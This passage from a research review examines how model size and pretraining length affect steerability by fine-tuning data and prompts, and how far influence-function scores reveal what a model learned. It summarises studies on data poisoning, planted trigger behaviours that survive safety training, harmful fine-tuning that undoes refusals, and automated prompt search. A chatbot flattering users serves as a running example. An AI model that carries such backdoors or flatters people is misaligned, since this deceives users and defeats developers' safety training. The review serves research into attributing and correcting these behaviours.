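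The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend for harmful requests and for hostility towards the politician. Bowen and colleagues suggest this could be because of how its developers trained it, or because its smallest version is unusually easy to change. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend becomes statistically significant for all three behaviours after five passes, but removing the one series that contradicts a trend is bound to make the trend look stronger.

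Earlier results were also mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports that larger models overwrote their knowledge more quickly in some settings. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, harmful data made a 770-million-parameter model misclassify 40% of negative texts as positive, compared with nearly 100% for models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In a second experiment, meant to make the models worse at other tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

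A smaller model can gain more from harmless data than a larger one. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a 600-million-parameter model's accuracy at sorting banking questions from 22.2% to 60.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model already did well, and full fine-tuning had diminishing returns for it on a broad set of unfamiliar tasks. A model that starts close to the target has little room to move towards it. Bowen and colleagues' models had all undergone safety training, so the large ones probably had plenty of room to become more harmful.

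### Reversion to earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that larger models do so more strongly. They first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers. They then trained the same models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Among Qwen models with 500 million, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the desired behaviour declined faster at first in the larger models, then more slowly.

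Their explanation treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. When new data disturb the model, the loss of fit to each earlier dataset is roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to alignment data}}{\text{loss of fit to pretraining data}}\sim\frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}.$$

If the pretraining corpus has a trillion tokens and the alignment data have 10 million, the same disturbance harms the fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining corpus. The derivation assumes the model fits all the datasets jointly, so it leaves out the order of training. In practice, the alignment data come after pretraining, and the last texts a model is trained on can have an unusually strong effect.

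Ji and colleagues also report that moving a model back towards an earlier stage of fine-tuning gives a lower training loss than moving it forward. This held in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the two directions use texts that the model generated at different stages, and those from the earlier stage may be easier to predict.

Ji and colleagues' results on model size agree with Bowen and colleagues' more than the title of Ji and colleagues' paper suggests. In both studies, a small amount of unwanted data generally changed larger models faster. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a return to pretrained behaviour, but larger models might respond faster to any new data. An experiment could test this by teaching the unwanted behaviour before the desired one. If larger models also moved faster towards the desired behaviour, general sensitivity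 would be the better explanation. Larger models may also have shown more of the desired behaviour before training on the unwanted data, so they could lose more of it.

Findings conflict more clearly on whether trained behaviour persists longer in larger models. Both Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training was less effective at removing planted behaviours from larger models. But Ji and colleagues found that larger models at first lost fine-tuned behaviour faster. The type of further training could explain the difference. Ji and colleagues used unwanted examples that directly oppose the behaviour they had taught, while safety training may never include the phrase that triggers a planted behaviour. If so, persistence depends on the later data as well as on model size.

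### Longer pretraining

The amount of pretraining can matter as much as the number of parameters. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did better on benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several other benchmarks, which put it level with a fine-tuned version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

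These saved versions were also taken at different learning rates, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise harmed predictions more in models that had trained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

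A simple linear network shows why this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ removes an error of $\sigma^2$, but it also creates new parameters' worth of structure for noise to damage. With noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in a network of width $d$, the loss after adding noise changes by about

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma-\sigma^2.$$

If $d=100$ and $\gamma^2=0.01$, this becomes $2\sigma-\sigma^2$. Learning a pattern of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Without noise, learning either pattern would help. Longer training adds weaker and weaker patterns, so the network keeps improving as long as its parameters are not disturbed.

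Models trained for longer can be more sensitive to fine-tuning data yet harder to steer with it. The same fine-tuning procedure changes them more, but some of the change is damage. Lowering the learning rate can reduce the damage, though it may also prevent the model from learning the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each task, the longest-trained small models did worse on two of the tasks they were fine-tuned for.

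Model size may offset the problem. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but it was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, it would begin in OLMo-7B at around 17 trillion tokens, but two models are not enough to tell whether it does.

Ji and colleagues found a similar effect of longer pretraining in TinyLlama. Among versions trained on 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, those trained on more tokens at first lost the desired behaviour faster. A pull back towards pretraining could explain this, but so could greater sensitivity to any disturbance. Ji and colleagues' theory implies that a model with a larger pretraining corpus should retain its pretrained knowledge better, whereas Springer and colleagues found that models lost more of this knowledge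 after longer pretraining. Ji and colleagues tracked only the fine-tuned behaviours in their experiments on pretraining length. Measuring the loss on pretraining text in the same runs would test the two explanations.

### Steering by prompt

A model that is hard to steer with training data can still be easy to steer with a prompt. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a prompt of up to 10 tokens, placed before a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, could make a chosen token the most probable next one. An automated search found such a prompt for the token that really came next more than 97% of the time in each of Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. The search succeeded at least 85% of the time when the chosen token was among the 75 to which the model already gave the highest probability.

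The search succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7B when targets were drawn evenly from the most to the least likely tokens. A few of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. All these figures are lower bounds, because the search can miss a prompt that works.

These results don't establish a trend with size. Prompts steered both Falcon models to the real next token close to 100% of the time, which leaves little room for a difference between them. Bhargava and colleagues also warn against comparing model families that split text into tokens differently. The Falcon models have 65,536 possible tokens and Llama-7B has about 30,000, so Falcon has roughly 2,500 times as many possible 10-token prompts.

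Once a developer freezes a model's parameters, prompts can still steer it but new training data cannot. The difference was less extreme in OLMo-1B, where longer pretraining improved answers to benchmark prompts but made the model perform worse after fine-tuning. Training data can also change how well a prompt steers. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on 250 documents gave one phrase a strong influence over the output.

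### Influence scores as a guide to steering

None of these scaling studies compares steerability with influence scores. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) gives some direct evidence on this, but for words in a model's own reasoning, not training examples. The researchers suppressed words that a judge had labelled inert, meaning the reasoning didn't depend on them. Suppressing the inert word with the highest influence raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for a random inert word and 0.7 for the one with the lowest influence. The scores therefore helped to locate useful changes.

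*From Reweighting to Rewriting* offers a closer test for training examples. It studies abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, in four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored each model's fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the 2.5% with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should discourage it. They then retrained each model with those examples removed or given double weight, keeping the rest of the data in the same order.

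The results were unstable and sometimes opposite to the scores' predictions. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. This is a serious problem because the scores are meant to predict this effect, at least for very small changes in weight.

Rewriting the answers worked much better. The researchers kept the same questions, and the models abstained more when the new answers were abstentions and less when they were direct answers. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples. Selecting by score had apparently picked out questions that affected the behaviour, even though the scores failed to predict the effect of the original answers. However, rewriting the highest-scoring examples often had a large early effect that faded during training.

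In a second test, the same researchers tried to make OLMo2-7B refuse more harmful requests. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the model's score on one set of harmful requests from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.795. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples also had an unwanted effect. The score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252, although the score on another set of harmless requests rose from 0.644 to 0.764.

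These comparisons are between examples within one model, so they can't show that a model with higher scores is easier to steer than a model with lower ones, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* doesn't test for a trend with size. Two existing designs could show whether models with higher scores also change more in the intended direction, if they were repeated with the same added texts at several model sizes. *f-INE* (2025) estimates how much individual examples influence Llama-3.1-8B's attitude to two subjects after biased examples are added, and allows for randomness in training. *Under the Influence* trains one model with the texts that carry a property and another without them, to confirm that the model learned the property from those texts.

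Such a test would also need to check what the models lose. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the loss of safety training to fine-tuning examples with large gradients, which are those the safety-trained model predicts badly. Large gradients also tend to raise influence scores, so a developer who chose examples by score alone could pick the ones most likely to undo earlier training.

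## What an influence score shows about what a model has learned

Suppose a chatbot flatters a user about a poem, and the training text with the highest influence score for that reply is a gushing review of a poetry book. The model learned to flatter from the review only if the reply would have been different without the review in training, and only if the difference came from the review's flattery rather than, for example, its subject. A developer who then deletes the 1,000 highest-scoring texts also assumes that scores for single texts predict the effect of removing many at once.

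### Scores and retraining

Koh and Liang's influence estimates closely matched the results of retraining for small models, but later studies of neural networks often found a poor match. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) explains that this matters because people use influence scores to find the training examples responsible for a prediction, then try to correct the prediction by removing or editing those examples and retraining. This only works if the scores predict the effect of retraining.

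In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues trace the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, whereas an influence function describes a small move away from the trained ones. Many parameter settings can fit the same data, so a fresh run may end up somewhere quite different.
- Damping holds the parameters near their trained values.
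- Training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum.
- The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product of the inverse curvature and the gradient.

Across all the tasks tested, the starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch. In a small transformer language model, unfinished training contributed the most.

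Unfinished training can hide the effect of removing a training example. For instance, a model predicts one number for everyone, and its four training examples have outcomes of 2, 2, 2 and 6. Full training would bring the prediction to the average, 3, but training stops early, at 2. A researcher then removes the 6 and trains until the loss stops falling. The prediction is again 2, because the extra training raised it by 1 and the removal lowered it by 1. The influence function, computed at the unfinished model, estimates that the removal lowers the prediction by $(6-2)/4=1$, which happens to be exactly right here.

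Bae and colleagues therefore propose a different target for the estimates, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta_s$ stands for the trained parameters, finished or not, the PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta_s)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

$D_i$ measures how far the prediction for training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The middle term favors a worse prediction for $z$, and the last term, which comes from damping, penalizes changes to the parameters. The PBRF is therefore the model that fits $z$ worse while changing the other predictions and the parameters as little as possible. In the example with four outcomes and no damping, it predicts 0.67, a fall of 1.33. The influence function is the straight-line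 estimate of that fall.

To compare the two targets, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and removed one random training image at a time, 20 for each network. The table shows how well influence scores correlated with the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
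| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so most of the retraining correlations are consistent with no relationship. The correlations with the PBRF are strong, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

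Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF and are not fragile estimates of retraining. Basu and colleagues had called them fragile and, in Bae and colleagues' summary, found that their accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the weight decay and the query. Both groups found a better match with stronger weight decay, but Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship with depth, whereas Hong and colleagues later did. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from the straight-line approximation shrank in wider networks. If that held for language models, scores could become more accurate with size in this one respect, but the evidence comes from a small network trained on a tenth of a digit dataset.

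Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. This defence of influence functions is reasonable, but it narrows what a score can show. The PBRF doesn't estimate the effect of retraining a model without an example, so a novelist couldn't use it to find out whether a chatbot could still describe her plot if the developer had left her book out. The same limit applies to the scores that Grosse and colleagues computed at four model sizes, because they targeted the PBRF.

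### Variation between training runs

Some of the mismatch may come from retraining, because any two runs differ partly by chance, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues pointed out.

Suppose that removing a text typically changes the average loss on a query by 0.01, while the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07 from chance alone. Even a perfect estimate of each text's average effect would have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the measured differences. Measuring one text's effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 200 runs with the text and 200 without it.

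Low correlations with single retraining runs are therefore weak evidence against influence functions. But the randomness in training also makes it harder to claim that a model learned something from a particular text. A score computed from one trained model may reflect a quirk of that run, and another run on the same corpus could rank the texts differently.

Methods based on unrolling avoid some of these problems by following the effect of a text through the actual training run. Suppose training on the text moves a parameter by a small amount. Each later step multiplies what is left of that displacement by $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, about 37% remains after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000. In a flatter direction, where $\eta h$ is 0.0001, about 90% remains after 1,000 steps. The result depends on when the model saw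 the text, whereas an ordinary influence function would give the text the same score wherever it came in the run. The calculation also doesn't require training to have finished.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues name two unrolling methods, SOURCE and MAGIC, that should match leave-one-out retraining more closely. They left both out of their experiments because the methods are hard to scale to many queries.

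### A test with a known cause

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether influence functions can find training examples that clearly caused a behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. Llama2 then answered about 90% of harmful requests, up from 0.24%. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised the share only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples, as a group, almost certainly caused the change.

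When half the fine-tuning data was harmful, the three influence estimators gave a harmful example the top score at least 92% of the time for Llama2. When the harmful share was 8%, they did so between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, which is no better than picking at random. For a reply with instructions for insider trading, one estimator gave the top score to advice on recycling paper. The estimators did somewhat better for Mistral, at 10–21%. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, put a harmful example first at least 96% of the time for both models.

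This is a serious failure, but it may be due more to the estimators than to influence functions in general. Li and colleagues computed scores only for the small adapters they trained, and didn't test EK-FAC. The simpler method succeeded, but it doesn't necessarily measure influence. Two texts about crime can have similar representations whether or not training on one changes what the model writes about the other.

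Li and colleagues' other tests are harder to interpret. In one, they checked whether the training example that each estimator scored as most influential belonged to the same class as the query. It did at least 94% of the time for arithmetic problems but only 27–44% of the time for sentences labelled by emotion. This test assumes that examples of the same class have the most influence, but they didn't check that by retraining.

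They give three reasons for the poor results: errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the possibility that parameters change without changing behaviour. The last reason applies less to the full formula, which estimates the change in loss by multiplying the parameter change by the query gradient. But even a correct estimate of the change in loss may be a poor guide to behaviour. If training doubles the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 0.2%, its log-probability rises by 0.69, yet the model still almost never refuses.

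### Shared words and shared meaning

Even if a score correctly predicted the result of retraining, the text might have changed the output for reasons unrelated to the property of interest. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured influence directly instead of estimating it. They fine-tuned separate copies of Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, each on a single statement about invented things, then measured how much the loss on every other statement changed.

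The measured influence depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. Training the model on "an A is a B" and "all Bs have a C" barely changed the probability of either "an A has a C" or "an A does not have a C". After training on a chain of causes that led from A to Z, the model was no more likely to write that A causes Z than that Z causes A. When Matelsky and colleagues put the same statements in the prompt instead, the model did much better on both tasks.

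A perfectly accurate influence score for Phi-3 would therefore often be high for texts that share words with the query. The experiment is narrow, because a single fine-tuning step on one sentence may teach a model less than seeing an idea in many wordings during pretraining. Still, it shows that better estimators alone wouldn't justify inferring from a high score what a model has learned.

### Splitting a corpus by property

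Sindlinger and colleagues tested this inference more directly, in pretraining. They removed every sentence they could detect that had a particular property from a training corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. If only the first model gets a question right, it probably learned the answer from the removed sentences. The researchers could then check whether those sentences had the highest influence scores for that question.

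The study used GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had about 125 million parameters, and those trained on 5.6 billion tokens had about 356 million, so any trend mixes the effects of more data and a larger model.

Four of the properties were grammatical patterns:

- Reflexive pronouns have to match their subject, as in "the boy hurt himself".
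- Words such as "anymore" usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore".
- Only some quantifiers can follow "there are", so "there are few cars" is correct but "there are all cars" is not.
- A question word such as "which" has to stay next to its noun, as in "Which girls ran?"

The table shows how often each model preferred the correct sentence to an incorrect one, first with the full corpus and then with the filtered one. Random guessing would give 50%.

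| Pattern | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 58% → 62% | 60% → 57% | 75% → 31% | 75% → 50% |
| Words that need negation | 34% → 18% | 41% → 26% | 73% → 46% | 86% → 54% |
| "There are" with quantifiers | 92% → 69% | 97% → 88% | 98% → 93% | 98% → 91% |
| Question words | 22% → 13% | 22% → 20% | 39% → 28% | 59% → 45% |

For three of the patterns, filtering hurt the models trained on at least 1.3 billion tokens more than the smallest ones. For the "there are" pattern, it hurt the smallest models more, probably because the pattern is easy to learn and the filter missed some examples.

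The researchers then scored about 5 million sentences for each pattern, using only questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect version. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the next table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property. K-FAC is the simpler predecessor of EK-FAC, and gradient similarity does not correct for curvature.

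| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Words that need negation | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "There are" with quantifiers | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Question words | 37% | 15% | 50% |

K-FAC did best on every pattern, but most of its top sentences for reflexives lacked the pattern. Keyword search found reflexives perfectly, but the researchers had identified these sentences by the pronouns they contain, which is what a keyword search matches. The influence rankings also depended heavily on particular words. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved for the largest model, 96% contained the same pronoun as the query, so they could have scored high for the word "himself" without teaching the model the rule for using it.

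Many of the top sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it does have a pronoun that matches its subject. With more training, more of the top sentences for reflexives were related in this way and fewer contained reflexives. For the other patterns, the share with the property changed little with the amount of training.

The result for reflexives also shows that the top-ranked sentences can have a property that the model hardly learned from them. K-FAC found many more reflexive sentences for the models trained on less text. Yet at 68 million tokens, removing those sentences raised accuracy slightly, with 276 of 1,000 questions changing from right to wrong and 312 from wrong to right.

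Developers often have no incorrect version of an output to compare with the correct one. When the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version alone, the results were similar for "there are" and question words but much worse for reflexives and words that need negation.

### Facts in the split corpora

Facts were harder to isolate than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mention only one. For the model trained on Wikipedia, this reduced the share of facts it knew by only about 3 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3% of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus. The model lost 261 facts but gained 158.

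The researchers attribute the gains to less competition between answers. A model trained without any text about Warsaw, for example, is less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. But chance differences between two training runs could also produce gains, along with about as many losses. With one run per corpus, it isn't clear how many of the 261 lost facts the model had learned from the removed sentences.

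For the lost facts, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and at most 35% did so for a model trained on the more general corpus. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half, and 22%, including some of the same sentences, were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers suspect that rescaling every gradient to length one gives a single name too much weight in a very short text.

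Sindlinger and colleagues find that high-scoring texts are relevant on average but often lack the property itself. They compared small models of a single design, and their filters were imperfect. In a check of 100 candidate sentences, 38% of the sentences that the question-word filter selected didn't have the pattern.

### Influential sentences without the property

Texts that lack a property can still be important for learning it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues looked for such texts. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences, excluded those that contained the pattern, and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained.

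They then retrained each model without those 60,000 sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they retrained with random sentences of similar length and word frequency removed instead. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 75 comparisons, by an average of 3 to 44 percentage points depending on the pattern, with a median of about 12. The test questions differed from those used to compute the scores.

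The effect was also specific to the pattern the sentences were selected for. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing sentences selected for another pattern.

One sentence selected for reflexives, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," has a reflexive with a matching subject but lacks the relative clause that the full pattern requires. Such partial matches were common. The selected sentences met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, across the 11 patterns where the researchers could measure this. They shared only slightly more words with the test questions than random sentences did, and removing them did more damage than removing sentences chosen by keyword search.

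For five patterns, the researchers also removed 60,000 random sentences that did contain the pattern, and this again did less damage than removing the high-scoring group. Because the comparison is between top-ranked sentences and random ones, it favours the high-scoring group and doesn't establish that indirect examples matter more than direct ones.

This is some of the best evidence that influence scores can identify texts that matter in retraining. However, it only supports the ranking of large groups, and Dai and colleagues caution that the scores may not predict the size of the effect of removing texts. The effects also tended to be largest for patterns the models barely knew. On one kind of question, the models were right only 31% of the time to begin with, so removing sentences may have changed a preference for certain templates rather than any real knowledge of grammar.

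### Queries that target a concept

High-scoring texts may lack the property a developer wants to explain because of the choice of query. If the query is a flattering reply about a poem, the score covers every word of the reply, including the words about poetry. Texts about poetry can then score high even if the developer only wants to explain the flattery.

One remedy is to subtract the influence on a similar output that lacks the property, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with their incorrect sentences. Another is to replace the query's loss with a direct measure of the concept, such as how strongly the model's internal state represents flattery, and use the gradient of that measure instead. This is possible because the influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters.

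Kowal and colleagues tested a concept-based influence score in *Concept Influence* (2026). According to Sindlinger and colleagues, ordinary scores favoured texts tied to general concepts in the query, while the concept-based version recovered texts with the target trait more directly. However, the method depends on how the concept is measured. If a measure of flattery also rises for any cheerful text, the top-ranked texts will be cheerful ones.

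### Adding up single scores

Developers usually care about the effect of a group of texts rather than that of one text in a corpus of millions. Adding up the scores of a group's members can give a very inaccurate estimate of the group's effect, even when every score is correct.

In the earlier example, two identical texts state an obscure fact. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% when trained on one or both copies, and 0.1% when trained on neither. Removing either copy alone then has no effect, so the leave-one-out effects sum to zero, but removing both lowers the log-probability of the answer by 6.8.

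An influence function usually gives each copy a small positive score instead of zero, but the sum is still far too low. Let $\theta$ stand for how well the model has learned the fact, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Each copy adds a loss of $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$, and a weak penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ pulls $\theta$ towards zero. With $k$ copies, the total loss is lowest at

$$\theta_k=\frac{k}{k+0.1},$$

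which is 0.95 for two copies, 0.91 for one and 0 for none. The influence function divides the gradient of one copy, 0.048, by the curvature, 2.1, and estimates that removing that copy lowers $\theta$ by 0.023. Adding the estimates for both copies gives 0.045. The real drop is 0.95, which is 21 times as large.

The sum of leave-one-out effects can also be higher than the effect of removing the texts together. Suppose one text names the ship a captain commanded and another gives the year that ship sank. A model that can combine them gives the right answer to "When did the captain's ship sink?" a probability of 50%. If either or both texts are missing, the probability is 1%. Removing either text alone lowers the log-probability by 3.9, so the leave-one-out effects sum to 7.8, but removing both texts also lowers it by only 3.9.

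Exact copies are easy to remove, and Sindlinger and colleagues removed them before computing their scores. Paraphrases are harder to find and can lower scores in the same way. For example, many news reports of one event could each score near zero even though the model learned about the event only from them. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a text taught the model nothing.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups by changing the weight of all their members together. For a tiny change in weight, the group's effect is the sum of its members' individual effects. For larger changes, the response becomes nonlinear and the members start to interact, so the paper compares its estimates with the full nonlinear response. This nonlinearity is consistent with Bae and colleagues' finding that the error of linear estimates rose sharply as they removed more examples.

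Researchers often validate influence scores by testing their sums, as Khaddaj and colleagues did with random subsets of images. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies the same kind of test, called the linear datamodeling score, to GPT-2, using 100 random halves of a dataset.

Scores can do well on this test and still be completely wrong about the effect of removing a single text. In the example with two identical texts, a quarter of the random halves contain both copies, half contain one and a quarter contain neither. If each copy has the same positive score, the sums take three values, but a model learns the fact from any half with at least one copy. The rank correlation is still about 0.82. That would count as a good result, although removing either copy alone from the full corpus changes nothing.

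### From a ranking to a test

A high influence score is best treated as a reason to test a text, or a group of similar texts, before others. The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* similarly describes the main practical use of influence functions as "formulating hypotheses" about how changes to a dataset would affect a model's behaviour. Its author saw no strong evidence that the scores could predict those effects reliably. The retraining results of Dai and colleagues now provide some evidence that they can for large groups of sentences in small models.

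To test the hypothesis that a model learned flattery from gushing reviews, a developer could retrain it several times without the highest-scoring reviews and several times without the same number of random texts of the same length. The developer should then test the models on new prompts, including some that have nothing to do with flattery. If removing the reviews reduces flattery no more than removing random texts, the hypothesis fails. If removing the reviews makes the model worse at everything, they were useful in general.

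If only flattery declines, the developer knows that the reviews mattered but not which of their features did. Rewriting the reviews to be lukewarm, with the same subject and length, would help separate the effect of the flattery from that of the rest of the text. To allow for duplicates, the developer should also look for other flattering texts with low scores and remove them along with the reviews in another run.

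This takes a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to validate their rankings and write that doing the same at a larger scale wasn't feasible for them. *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, another forum post, calls for approximations that come closer to full retraining without losing the efficiency that makes influence functions attractive. Until then, a developer can run the test on a smaller model, but Grosse and colleagues found that the highest-scoring texts can differ a lot between model sizes. A hypothesis about a large model may fail in a small one because the small model never learned the property in the same way.
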